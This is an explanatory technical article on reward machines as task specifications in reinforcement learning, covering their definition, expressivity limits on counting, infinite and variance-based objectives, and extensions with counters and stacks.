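# Where reward machines fall short as task specifications

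## What is a reward machine, and what must be supplied before it specifies a task?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events from an environment and outputs the reward a learning agent earns at each step. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines for tasks in which the order of events matters, such as fetching something before delivering it, or patrolling four places in turn. As a task specification, a reward machine has three limits that follow from how it works: its memory is finite, it depends on separate software to detect the events, and the right machine is hard to infer from examples.

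### Rewards that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, a sum in which a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth move is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start, so shorter routes score better. (In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent does not see the full state.)

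The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A simple errand violates this assumption. The standard test bed is a small office drawn as a grid. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) places a coffee machine at (3, 6) and an office at (4, 4) on a grid of 12 columns and 9 rows. The agent observes its own position and moves up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office.

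In their example, the agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and goes down twice into the office, earning a reward of 1. Another four-move route from the same start (down, up, down, down) never reaches the coffee machine and should earn nothing. Both routes end with the same move, from (4, 5) down to (4, 4). A reward function r(s, a, s′) that depends only on position and action must return the same number for that move in both cases, so it cannot give 1 on the first route and 0 on the second. A reward that depends on history in this way is non-Markovian.

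The problem of rewards that depend on history predates reward machines. *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, considers an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. One remedy it discusses is to add the relevant history to the state, so that the ordinary methods apply again. Doing this well by hand "requires considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged state space is to stay small, and the paper automates it by attaching a temporal logic formula to each state. A reward machine also carries the relevant history alongside the state, in a form that a person can easily draw.

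### The parts of the machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the machine by five parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states. The current machine state is all that the machine retains of the past.
- u₀, the machine state in which every episode starts.
- F, a set of terminal states that end the episode. It may be empty, for tasks such as an endless patrol.
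- δᵤ, the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the latest events and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ, the reward function.

In a simple reward machine, the kind used in most examples, δᵣ returns a number that depends on the machine state and the latest events. In the full definition, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over (s, a, s′). A robot's reward can then include, for instance, a small penalty for the force it applies to its joints, in addition to the reward for the task.

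The events come from a vocabulary P of propositions, which are named yes-or-no conditions. The office has eight: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked places A, B, C and D. A labelling function L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ takes one step (s, a, s′) in the environment and returns its label, the set of propositions true at that step. Here 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P. Eight propositions allow 2⁸ = 256 labels, but only nine can occur in this office because each cell carries at most one mark. In the 2018 definition, L depended only on the state. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues widened it in *LTL and Beyond* to include the action and the previous state, which makes it easier to name events that are changes of state, such as movement.

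The coffee task usually also requires the agent not to step on any of the decorations around the office, because it would break them. The machine needs two non-terminal states, u₀ for when the agent has no coffee and u₁ for when it does. In u₀, the label {coffee} moves the machine to u₁. In u₁, the label {office} ends the episode with a reward of 1. In either state, {decoration} ends the episode with a reward of 0. Every other label leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0.

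The sequence of labels from one episode is its trace. Following Parac and colleagues, the trace here opens with the label of the starting cell, and the successful route runs like this:

| Move | Position | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (4, 6) | { } | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
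| down | (4, 4) | {office} | u₁ → end | 1 |

A failed trace might be { }, {coffee}, { }, {decoration}. The machine goes from u₀ to u₁ at the second label, stays there for one step, and ends at the fourth with a total reward of 0. The route that skipped the coffee machine produces { }, { }, { }, { }, {office}. After this trace the machine is still in u₀ and the episode continues, so the agent has neither succeeded nor failed and can still go back for the coffee.

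Small choices in the machine determine the reward in cases that its designer may never have considered. In the 2018 version of this machine, reaching the office with coffee gives a reward of 1 whatever else is true at that step. The 2020 version adds the condition "and no decoration". The two versions differ on the label {office, decoration}, which never occurs in this grid, but they would specify different tasks in a building with a decoration at the office location.

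### Making the reward Markovian again

Letting the policy depend on the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state fixes the problem with the last move. Stepping down from (4, 5) gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in u₁ and 0 if it is in u₀. The agent needs no other history, because u already records whether it has been to the coffee machine.

In general, the pairs form a new Markov decision process. The chance of moving from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ under action a is p(s′ | s, a) when u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and zero otherwise. The environment's transition probabilities are unchanged, and the current machine state and the label determine the next machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in this combined process as in the original task with its machine attached. Standard algorithms therefore still apply and keep their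 convergence guarantees, but the state space is larger. The 108 cells of the office become 216 pairs for the coffee task, and a machine with 50 working states would make 5,400.

### Finite automata and regular languages

Reward machines are finite-state machines, which computer scientists have studied since the mid-twentieth century. Another machine of this kind, the deterministic finite automaton, has a fixed set of states, reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, and moves between states by a fixed rule. It accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. The set of sequences it accepts is its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it.

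One example is the set of all sequences in which "coffee" occurs an even number of times. An automaton can recognize this set with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each "coffee" switches the state, and every other symbol leaves it unchanged. On the sequence coffee, mail, coffee, the automaton goes from even to odd, stays at odd, and returns to even, where it accepts. The state records whether the count is even or odd, but not the count itself.

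The set of sequences in which "office" occurs at some point after "coffee" is also regular. An automaton needs three states to recognize it: no coffee yet, coffee but no office since, and done. This is the coffee task without the decorations.

A simple reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a number at each step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole sequence at the end. It can therefore give two histories different rewards only if a regular language separates them. It can express sequences, loops, subtasks that can be done in either order, and prohibitions that always apply, but not tasks that require counting without a limit.

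### Why people adopted them

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learning algorithm. In their main method, the algorithm works out after each real step what the next machine state and the reward would have been from every machine state, and learns from all of these hypothetical steps at once. For example, if an agent using ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, enters the office without coffee, it learns only that the office is a poor place to look for coffee. With the reward machine, the agent also learns from the same step how to reach the office once it has coffee.

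The gains were large in most tests. On a simulated running robot that had to shuttle between two points for 1,000 steps, the method averaged 9 laps by the end of training. A variant that learned a separate skill for each machine transition averaged about 6, because it sprinted toward each turning point and overshot. On another task with the same robot, which gave a reward only at the end of a chain of five checkpoints, the variant did better and the main method was unreliable. The main method also needs more computation, because it makes one update for every machine state where plain Q-learning makes a single update.

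Another attraction was that reward machines could be translated from existing formal languages. One is linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers already use similar logics to specify hardware and software. Camacho and colleagues showed how to turn regular expressions and formulas of several such logics into reward machines. They compile each formula into a finite automaton, then attach a reward to reaching its accepting states. Their formula for the coffee task requires that the agent never reach a decoration, that it eventually get coffee and after that eventually reach the office, and that, once it has coffee, it not visit the office before the final step. The third requirement, which is easy to forget, only stops the agent from collecting its reward twice. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length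 of the formula, although the available tools work well in practice. Combining formulas multiplies the sizes of their automata, so three automata with 4, 4 and 5 states can yield a machine with as many as 80.

A drawn machine is also easier to inspect than a page of reward code, which matters more now that language models write some of these machines. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce machines from plain-English task descriptions, while a second model critiqued them and a person could approve or correct the result. They found the machines readable and easy to modify. Agents trained with the machines solved three long grid-world puzzles on which no comparison method made progress.

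### What the designer must supply

A reward machine does not specify a task on its own. For the coffee task, someone must also supply the vocabulary of propositions on the machine's arrows and a labelling function that detects those propositions in the environment. In the office grid, the labelling function is easy to overlook because it is just a lookup table with 108 entries, but a robot with a camera needs a perception system to do the same job.

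Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, regard the labelling function as the main obstacle to wider use. The user has to build one for each environment, general enough to serve many tasks and specific enough for the one at hand. Without a suitable labelling function, they argue, a reward machine cannot represent even a Markovian task, because if a certain cell should give a reward, some proposition has to single out that cell. This is compatible with Toro Icarte and colleagues' statement that a machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, because the two papers use different definitions. Krug and Neider mean simple reward machines, which receive only labels. The one-state result uses the full definition, where the machine can output an arbitrary function of (s, a, s′), and the designer has written the whole reward by hand inside the single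 state.

The full definition does not avoid this problem when rewards depend on history. Parac and colleagues require the labels to preserve enough of the history for the trace to determine the reward. Without "coffee" in the vocabulary, the two four-move routes to the office both yield { }, { }, { }, { }, {office}. Any machine, however large, is in the same state after both routes, and the last move is the same, so it must reward both routes or neither.

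Language and vision models can now draft all three components. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model writes the propositions and the machine from a task description, and a vision-language model labels the images. Parac and Ardon treat those labels as unreliable and track the probability that the task is in each machine state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy, but the theorem takes the vocabulary and the labelling function as given, so it does not cover the work of supplying them. If the labelling function outputs "coffee" at the mail room and nowhere else, the theorem still holds. The agent learns the shortest safe route from the mail room to the office and receives its reward of 1 even though it arrives without coffee.

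## Which tasks can no reward machine express?

Toro Icarte and colleagues state exactly which rewards a reward machine can express, using regular expressions, which are patterns that join, repeat and choose between symbols. A reward machine can express a reward if a finite set of regular expressions over steps (s, a, s′) sorts the possible histories into classes, and the reward depends on the history only through its class. No reward machine, however many states it has, can express a reward that separates histories by a property that regular expressions cannot describe.

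Both halves of the result follow from the link between reward machines and finite automata. The histories that lead to a given machine state form a regular language, so a machine with k states sorts histories into k regular classes. Conversely, a designer can build an automaton for each regular expression, run the automata in parallel, and treat each combination of their states as one machine state.

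This is the most that any reward machine could express. The regular expressions refer to full steps, but a machine's transitions depend only on labels, so a coarse vocabulary rules out more tasks, as leaving out "coffee" did in the office example.

### Matching an unknown number

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives a task that no reward machine can express. The agent moves around a grid in which some cells carry letters. One cell shows A until the agent has observed it N times, then shows B. N varies between episodes and has no upper limit. The agent sees only its own position and the letter there. It earns a reward of 1 for observing A N times, then B, then C exactly N times.

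Suppose a machine with k states gave the right rewards. The number of A's can range from 1 to k + 1, which is more counts than there are states, so two different counts, i and j with i < j, must leave the machine in the same state. From that state, the same labels always produce the same rewards. Now suppose the agent observes B once and then C i times. After i A's, the last C completes the task, so the reward should be 1. After j A's, the agent still needs j − i more C's, so the reward should be 0. The machine gives the same reward in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

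For example, a machine with the states "no A", "one A" and "two or more" is in the same state after two A's as after three. If it rewards the sequence A, A, B, C, C, it also rewards A, A, A, B, C, C, which has one fewer C than A.

Letting the output depend on (s, a, s′) does not help here, because the last step is the same move onto the same cell in both cases. The agent has no record of the count either, since its policy depends only on the environment state and the machine state.

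### Bounded and unbounded counts

A common summary of this result, that reward machines cannot count, is too broad. Versions of it appear in several papers. Toro Icarte and colleagues give "counting how many times a state has been reached" as an example of what a reward machine cannot express, and Bester and colleagues repeat the example. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, list counting among the behaviours that reward machines fail to capture.

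A reward machine can count up to any fixed number by using one state for each value. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The machine for this task has three states, for no visits, one visit, and more than one. A machine can also keep a count that wraps around, such as whether the count is odd or even, or the hour on a twelve-hour clock, however long the episode lasts.

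A reward machine cannot distinguish every count from every other, which is necessary for matching N A's with N C's. It also cannot give n points for the nth visit to a cell with no limit on n, because with finitely many machine states and finitely many possible steps (s, a, s′), it can give only finitely many different rewards. If "counting" means reporting the number itself, Toro Icarte and colleagues' example is correct.

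### Ways round the limit

In practice, episodes end, and if their length is bounded, only finitely many traces are possible. Every finite set of traces is a regular language, so some reward machine exists for every task with a bound on episode length. This includes the tasks in Bester and colleagues' experiments, which cap episode length.

The cost is in the number of states. If N is at most n, the machine for the matching task needs:

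- n + 1 states for the number of A's so far, from 0 to n
- n states for the number of C's still owed after the B, from n down to 1
- 2 terminal states, for success and failure.

The machine has 2n + 3 states in total, or 203 for n = 100. A successful episode with two A's passes through "0 seen", "1 seen", "2 seen", "2 owed", "1 owed" and "success". A designer could merge the two terminal states, since neither gives any further reward. No two of the other 2n + 1 states can merge, because for every pair, some continuation earns the reward from one state but not the other. The machine works only up to its bound, so the one with 203 states has no correct response to an episode with 101 A's.

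A reward machine needs more states to track two counts than to track one. In another of Bester and colleagues' tasks, an agent collects a varying amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item, and delivers everything. While making coffee, it has to remember how much mail it holds and how many coffees it has made. With up to 100 items of mail, there are about 5,000 possible pairs of counts. Bester and colleagues needed complex algorithms to generate the reward machines for this task, and they consider such machines hard to specify and check.

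Tasks that depend on the order of events can be even harder for a reward machine to express. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze in which the agent must retrace its path. Ten moves in four directions already allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences that a reward machine would have to tell apart.

The environment state sometimes includes the count. Suppose the agent picked up a token at each A and handed one over at each C. The number of tokens in hand would be part of the environment state, and the labelling function could output the proposition "no tokens left". The machine would then need only two working states, one for before the B and one for after it, but the environment would need infinitely many states if N has no limit. The labelling function cannot keep its own tally, because by definition it depends only on a single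 step (s, a, s′), and a tally would add a second memory outside the machine.

Another possibility is to reward each event as it happens. Suppose the agent should receive one point for every visit to A, all at the end of the episode. No finite machine can give this total at the end if the number of visits is unlimited, but a machine with one state can give 1 point at each visit. Without discounting (γ = 1), every finished episode has the same return under both schemes. If every episode finishes, each policy's expected return is also the same, so the same policies are best under both.

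With discounting, the timing of rewards matters. Suppose an episode has ten moves, with visits to A on moves 2, 4 and 6, and γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 for each visit gives a return of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 2.22. A lump sum of 3 on the tenth move is worth 3 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 1.16 and, unlike the per-visit rewards, gives the agent a reason to finish early. If the episode can end after any move, step-by-step rewards match the lump sum exactly only if each one equals the new count minus 1/γ times the old count. With γ = 0.9 and n visits so far, a step without a visit then has a reward of −n/9. This reward depends on n, so the machine must again track an unbounded count.

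Rewarding each event separately does not let a reward machine express the matching task, even without discounting. If each A earns −1 and each C earns +1, the total keeps rising as the agent visits C, so the agent never has a reason to stop. More generally, the machine is in the same state after i A's as after j A's, so any continuation earns the same future rewards in both cases. The rewards already received for the A's differ, but the agent can no longer change them, so the number of C's that is best in one case is also best in the other.

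### Tasks that never end

It is easy to set up an endless patrol with a reward machine, but harder to specify exactly that the agent should visit A infinitely often. Camacho and colleagues translate two kinds of temporal-logic formula over infinite traces into reward machines. Any violation of a "safe" formula can be detected after finitely many steps, and so can any satisfaction of a "co-safe" formula. "A infinitely often" is neither, because no finite trace determines whether the agent will keep returning to A.

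The difficulty in expressing a task such as "A infinitely often" comes from discounting, not memory. A tiny automaton can recognise this task. The task is ω-regular, which means that a finite automaton can recognise the set of infinite sequences that satisfy it by checking which of the automaton's states or transitions recur forever. But suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and each visit to A earns a reward of 1. An agent that visits A on each of its first 20 moves and never again fails the task but earns about 8.78, while an agent that visits A on every tenth move forever does the task and earns about 0.59.

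A different choice of rewards cannot solve this in general. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that discounted rewards fail even for the simpler task of eventually reaching a goal, if the designer must choose the rewards and discount factor without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Their proof uses an environment where the agent has two options. A quick move either reaches the goal at once or leaves the agent stuck for good. A slow move leads to a waiting state, where each further move has some chance of reaching the goal.

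If the quick move always succeeds and the waiting state is a trap, a correct reward must give the quick move a higher return by some margin. Discounting makes rewards after a certain number of steps too small to overturn that margin. If the wait is instead very long but certain to end, and the quick move has a small chance of failure, the returns hardly change. The quick move therefore still has the higher return, although waiting is now the only way to reach the goal with certainty. The goal state repeats its label forever once the agent is there, so the same argument applies to the task of seeing that label infinitely often.

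The table gives returns for a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, with a quick move that succeeds 80% of the time.

| Discount factor | Chance of reaching the goal per move while waiting | Return, quick | Return, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Raising the discount factor fixes the problem in any one row, but a longer wait brings it back. Alur and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't rely on the machine being finite, so it also holds for discounted rewards that depend on the whole history in any way.

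*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and uses continuity to reach a related result. Suppose an agent stands next to its goal and steps onto it with probability ε at each move. It eventually arrives with probability 1 if ε is positive and probability 0 if ε is zero, so temporal logic ranks all the policies with positive ε equally and puts ε = 0 below them. A reward machine with discounting can't express this ranking, because a tiny change in the policy can only change the expected return by a tiny amount. If the return is the same for every positive ε, it must also be the same at zero.

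*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using a reward that looks natural. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each round. An electrical wire hangs across the passage between rooms A and B. The robot can go from A to B through D and C and then retrace its steps, which is slow but safe. Or it can try to fix the wire and then use a shorter loop. Trying the repair has a 1 in 5 chance of disabling the robot, but it gives the higher expected discounted reward.

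Their remedy, the ω-regular reward machine, marks some transitions as accepting. The agent's first priority is to maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and discounted reward comes second. An agent trained with this objective learned the safe patrol.

A higher discount factor might not have been enough. If all the passages between neighbouring rooms are equally long, a safe round takes six passages and a short one takes four. In the long run, the safe robot completes 1/6 ≈ 0.17 rounds per passage, while the robot that attempts the repair averages 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. Rewarding each round favours speed, even though the instruction to patrol forever requires only that the rounds continue.

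Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step gives better results if the machine rewards the right thing. For the task of eventually reaching a goal, Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 0 on each step until the agent arrives and 1 on every step afterwards. The long-run average is then 1 if the agent ever arrives and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success.

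For the task "visit A infinitely often", Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only labels works in every environment, even with average reward. This is because the gaps between visits can be arbitrarily long. As they grow, the average reward falls towards the average for never visiting A. The machine's rewards then favour a gamble that usually leads to constant visits, but occasionally to none, over visits that are rare but certain to continue.

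Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for one environment could do better. Le and colleagues proved that it could, for every ω-regular task. Their machine reads the full step (s, a, s′) and is built from the environment's sets of states and actions, so the designer needs a new machine for each environment. The machine gives an average reward of 1 only if the agent settles into a recurring pattern of behaviour that satisfies the task. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average reward for such tasks, with a variant of reward machines that allows probabilistic and nondeterministic transitions.

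Another option is to change the task so that delay matters. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) uses a version of linear temporal logic whose operators include discounting. If all the operators in a formula share one discount factor, a reward machine can reproduce the formula's value exactly. This approach suits a designer who prefers early success.

The most recent work, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), avoids rewards altogether. It focuses on reaching a goal, because the harder part of any ω-regular task reduces to that problem. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it gathers enough data to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of error. The assumption eventually becomes true, and the chances of error add up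 to a finite number, so with probability 1 every policy after some stage is exactly optimal. The user cannot tell in advance which stage, because it depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### Objectives about the spread of outcomes

Some objectives cannot be expressed by any reward on individual histories, even with unlimited memory and no discounting. Let f(h) be the total reward for a complete history h, and let P(h) be the probability that a policy produces it. The expected return is the sum of P(h) × f(h) over all histories, which is linear in P. So if an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns.

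A cap on variance does not behave this way. Suppose each episode produces either 0 or 10 units of some good, and the designer wants the variance across episodes to be at most 9. If the agent produces 10 with probability p, the variance is 100p(1 − p), so the cap allows p up to 0.1 and from 0.9 upwards, but nothing in between. For any choice of f, expected reward is linear in p, so if it is above some threshold at p = 0 and p = 1, it is also above that threshold at p = 0.5, which the cap forbids. No choice of f can therefore express the cap.

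A task can also have a best policy that no reward machine can single out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a guaranteed return of 5 with a gamble that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has a higher mean, 5.5, but a variance of 30.25. A designer who wants the highest mean with a variance of at most 9 should have the agent gamble in about 30% of episodes. Under any reward on histories, the expected return is linear in the share of episodes with a gamble, so either always gambling is best, never gambling is best, or all shares are equally good, including the 100% share that exceeds the variance limit.

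Limits on accident rates have the same structure. Suppose a robot breaks a decoration in 20% of episodes on a fast route and never on a slow one, and the owner will accept breakage in up to 5% of episodes. The fastest acceptable policy takes the fast route in a quarter of episodes. A fixed penalty for each breakage can make the robot always take the fast route, never take it, or be indifferent, but it cannot make taking it a quarter of the time the only optimal policy. Subramani and colleagues give a similar case, in which the designer wants a certain history to occur with at least 50% probability and has no preference among probabilities above that. Any reward that encourages the history also encourages the agent to go past 50%.

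A reward on histories can express a preference between distributions over histories if and only if the preference meets four conditions. It must rank every pair of distributions, contain no cycles, have no sudden jumps, and keep two distributions in the same order when each is mixed with the same third one. This is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) states for distributions over histories.

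The variance cap violates the last condition. "Always 0" and "always 10" are equally acceptable, but mixing "always 0" half and half with "always 10" is unacceptable, while mixing "always 10" with itself changes nothing. Even when all four conditions hold, the reward may be too complex for a reward machine. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that it may require complete memory of the history.

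Reward machines can express some kinds of caution. A designer who simply prefers the sure 5 to the gamble can set the reward to the square root of each outcome, which gives 2.24 for the sure option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards cannot, in general, transform an episode's total in this way. A reward machine can, if there are few enough possible totals for its states to track.

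Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A history records where the agent went, so if the agent never turned back, the history doesn't show whether it could have. A designer who already knows which states have no way back can add a proposition that marks them and forbid the agent from entering them, which turns the instruction into an ordinary safety rule.

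## What do counters and stacks add, and what do they cost?

Adding a memory that can grow is one remedy for a machine with too few states. A counter stores a number, which is enough to match N A's with N C's for every N, while a stack stores a sequence and can be used to retrace a path. Either can make the specification much shorter, but the agent may still have to learn what to do for each possible state of the memory.

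### Counting reward automata

The counting reward automaton of Bester and colleagues has the states of a reward machine plus k counters. Each counter holds a whole number that can't fall below zero and has no upper limit. Its transition function has the form

δ : U × (2ᴾ ∪ {ε}) × {0, 1}ᵏ → (U ∪ F) × ℤᵏ.

The inputs are the machine state, the latest label, and one bit per counter for whether the counter is zero. The outputs are the next machine state and a fixed integer, possibly negative, to add to each counter. A second function gives the reward for the same inputs. The symbol ε stands for a silent transition, which the machine makes without reading a label. A counter affects the next transition only through the zero test, so counts of 2 and 3 have the same effect on that transition.

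The automaton for the matching task needs only two working states. In u₀ it adds 1 for each A, and in u₁ it subtracts 1 for each C. The sequence A, A, B, C, C runs like this:

| Label | Zero test | Machine state | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | zero | u₀ → u₀ | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| {A} | not zero | u₀ → u₀ | 1 → 2 | 0 |
| {B} | not zero | u₀ → u₁ | 2 → 2 | 0 |
| {C} | not zero | u₁ → u₁ | 2 → 1 | 0 |
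| {C} | not zero | u₁ → u₁ | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| none (silent) | zero | u₁ → end | 0 | 1 |

The last row is necessary because the machine tests the counter for zero before subtracting. When the machine reads the final C, the counter is still at 1, which the machine can't distinguish from any other positive number. After A, A, A, B, C, C, the counter is at 1 and the agent gets no reward.

A counting reward automaton can check a threshold of any size with one counter and a handful of states. Suppose the agent sees A some number of times and then B, and should go on to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. A transition can add any fixed number, so the machine can set the counter to M at the start, subtract 1 for each A, and leave it at zero once it gets there. With M = 3, two A's leave the counter at 1, so the agent should go to C, while five A's leave it at 0, so the agent should go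 to D. Donnelly and colleagues, who give this example, calculate that because of the zero test the automaton needs about M states or counters, one for each value below the threshold, but their calculation assumes that the counter starts at zero and goes up.

Their experiment with numbers in the environment reveals a more serious restriction. One cell shows a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent must then visit B, C, and finally D, N times. A counting reward automaton takes only yes-or-no propositions as input, so its designer has to write a separate transition for each possible number. The automata they tested covered numbers up to 3 and failed on all larger ones. Donnelly and colleagues instead use the Runtime Monitoring Language, which engineers use to check running software against a specification. Its rules can store a value from an event and use it later, so one rule covers every N,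 and their agent learned the task for all ten values. They leave open exactly which tasks the language can express, and which questions about its specifications an algorithm can decide.

### What two counters can compute

With two counters, a machine can carry out any computation. The standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer is the Turing machine, which follows a finite set of rules and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A two-counter machine can imitate any Turing machine:

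- Cut the tape at the current position. Each half is then a stack, with the nearest cell on top. Moving along the tape takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.
- Store a stack of 0s and 1s as a binary number whose last digit is the top of the stack. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 5. Pushing another 1 gives 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. To double a counter, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and adds 2 to a spare counter until the original is empty.
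- Two stacks stored this way take at most four counters. Pack their values a, b, c and d into the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ7ᵈ, and use the other real counter as the spare. The values 1, 0, 2 and 0 become 2 × 25 = 50. To add 1 to b, the machine triples this to 150.

This power makes specifications harder to check. A designer might want to know whether any trace can earn the reward, because a task that no behaviour satisfies is probably a mistake. A program can check this for a simple reward machine by following the arrows from the initial state, but no program can do so for every automaton with two counters.

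The reason is Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually halts. Given any program, a designer could build a two-counter automaton that simulates the program a little further with each label and gives a reward of 1 if the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether some trace earns the reward could therefore also decide whether the program halts. For similar reasons, no algorithm can always decide whether two such automata specify the same task.

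Many individual automata are still easy to check, including the two-state one above. If episode length and the number of silent transitions are both limited, a program can in principle try every case.

### Pushdown reward machines

Varricchione and colleagues propose a smaller extension, the pushdown reward machine, which has one stack. The stack can grow without limit, but the machine can read only the top symbol. Each transition depends on the machine state, the label and the top symbol. It sets the next machine state, gives a reward, and replaces the top symbol with a string of symbols, which may be empty. The machine can also make silent transitions, but only where no transition that reads a label could apply.

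In their maze task, the agent looks for a treasure and then has to return to its starting point by the same path in reverse. The machine has four states, for searching, returning, success and failure. During the search, it pushes the direction of each move onto the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. Any other move fails the task. If the treasure is two cells to the right and one down, a successful episode looks like this:

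| Move | Label | Machine state | Stack after the move, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | {right} | searching | right |
| right | {right} | searching | right, right |
| down | {down, treasure} | searching → returning | down, right, right |
| up | {up} | returning | right, right |
| left | {left} | returning | right |
| left | {left, exit} | returning → success | empty |

A pushdown reward machine can do everything a counting reward automaton with one counter can. Varricchione and colleagues give a general translation, in which a stack of n identical tokens represents a count of n and a special symbol at the bottom marks zero. The reverse isn't true, because a single counter can't store the order of the moves in a long path.

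A stack also has limits that two counters don't. In Bester and colleagues' mail-and-coffee task, a machine with a stack can match the coffees to the mail by removing a token for each coffee, but this empties the stack, and the machine needs the number of pieces of mail again for the deliveries. A machine with two counters can keep that number by subtracting 1 from the first counter and adding 1 to the second for each coffee.

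| Machine | Example of a task it can express but the machines above it cannot | Can an algorithm always decide whether some trace earns the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | – | yes |
| One counter | N A's, then B, then N C's | yes |
| One stack | retrace a path | yes |
| Two counters | n items of mail, n coffees, n deliveries | no |

An algorithm can also decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same sequences, as Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997. A designer who needs only a stack therefore has a reason not to use two counters.

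### The cost to the learner

With these extensions, the agent's policy may have to depend on the counters or the stack as well as on the environment state and the machine state, because the right action can differ between situations that are otherwise identical. Donnelly and colleagues compared their agent with one from an earlier system that used the same specification language but hid the specification's state from the agent. Even with N fixed at 1, the earlier agent did not learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes.

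Bester and colleagues limit the length of episodes, so a counter's value can't exceed the number of steps times the largest amount that one transition can add. For example, an automaton on the 108-cell office grid might have three working states and two counters, with episodes of 200 steps and additions of 1. Each counter then has 201 possible values, so the table of action values could need 108 × 3 × 201² ≈ 13.1 million rows. Most of these combinations may never occur, but an agent with the plain reward machine for the coffee task needs only 216 rows.

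A counter shortens the specification but doesn't necessarily make the task easier to learn. In the matching task with N up to 100, the counting automaton has two working states instead of 201. But its counter can take any value from 0 to 100 before the B and from 100 down to 1 after it, so the agent still has 201 combinations of state and counter value to learn.

Bester and colleagues use counterfactual Q-learning to reduce the number of real steps the agent needs. The algorithm extends Toro Icarte and colleagues' hypothetical steps to every combination of machine state and counter values, and it converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. In the office example, one real step could trigger 3 × 201² = 121,203 updates, although the algorithm can make fewer by considering only counter values that have already occurred.

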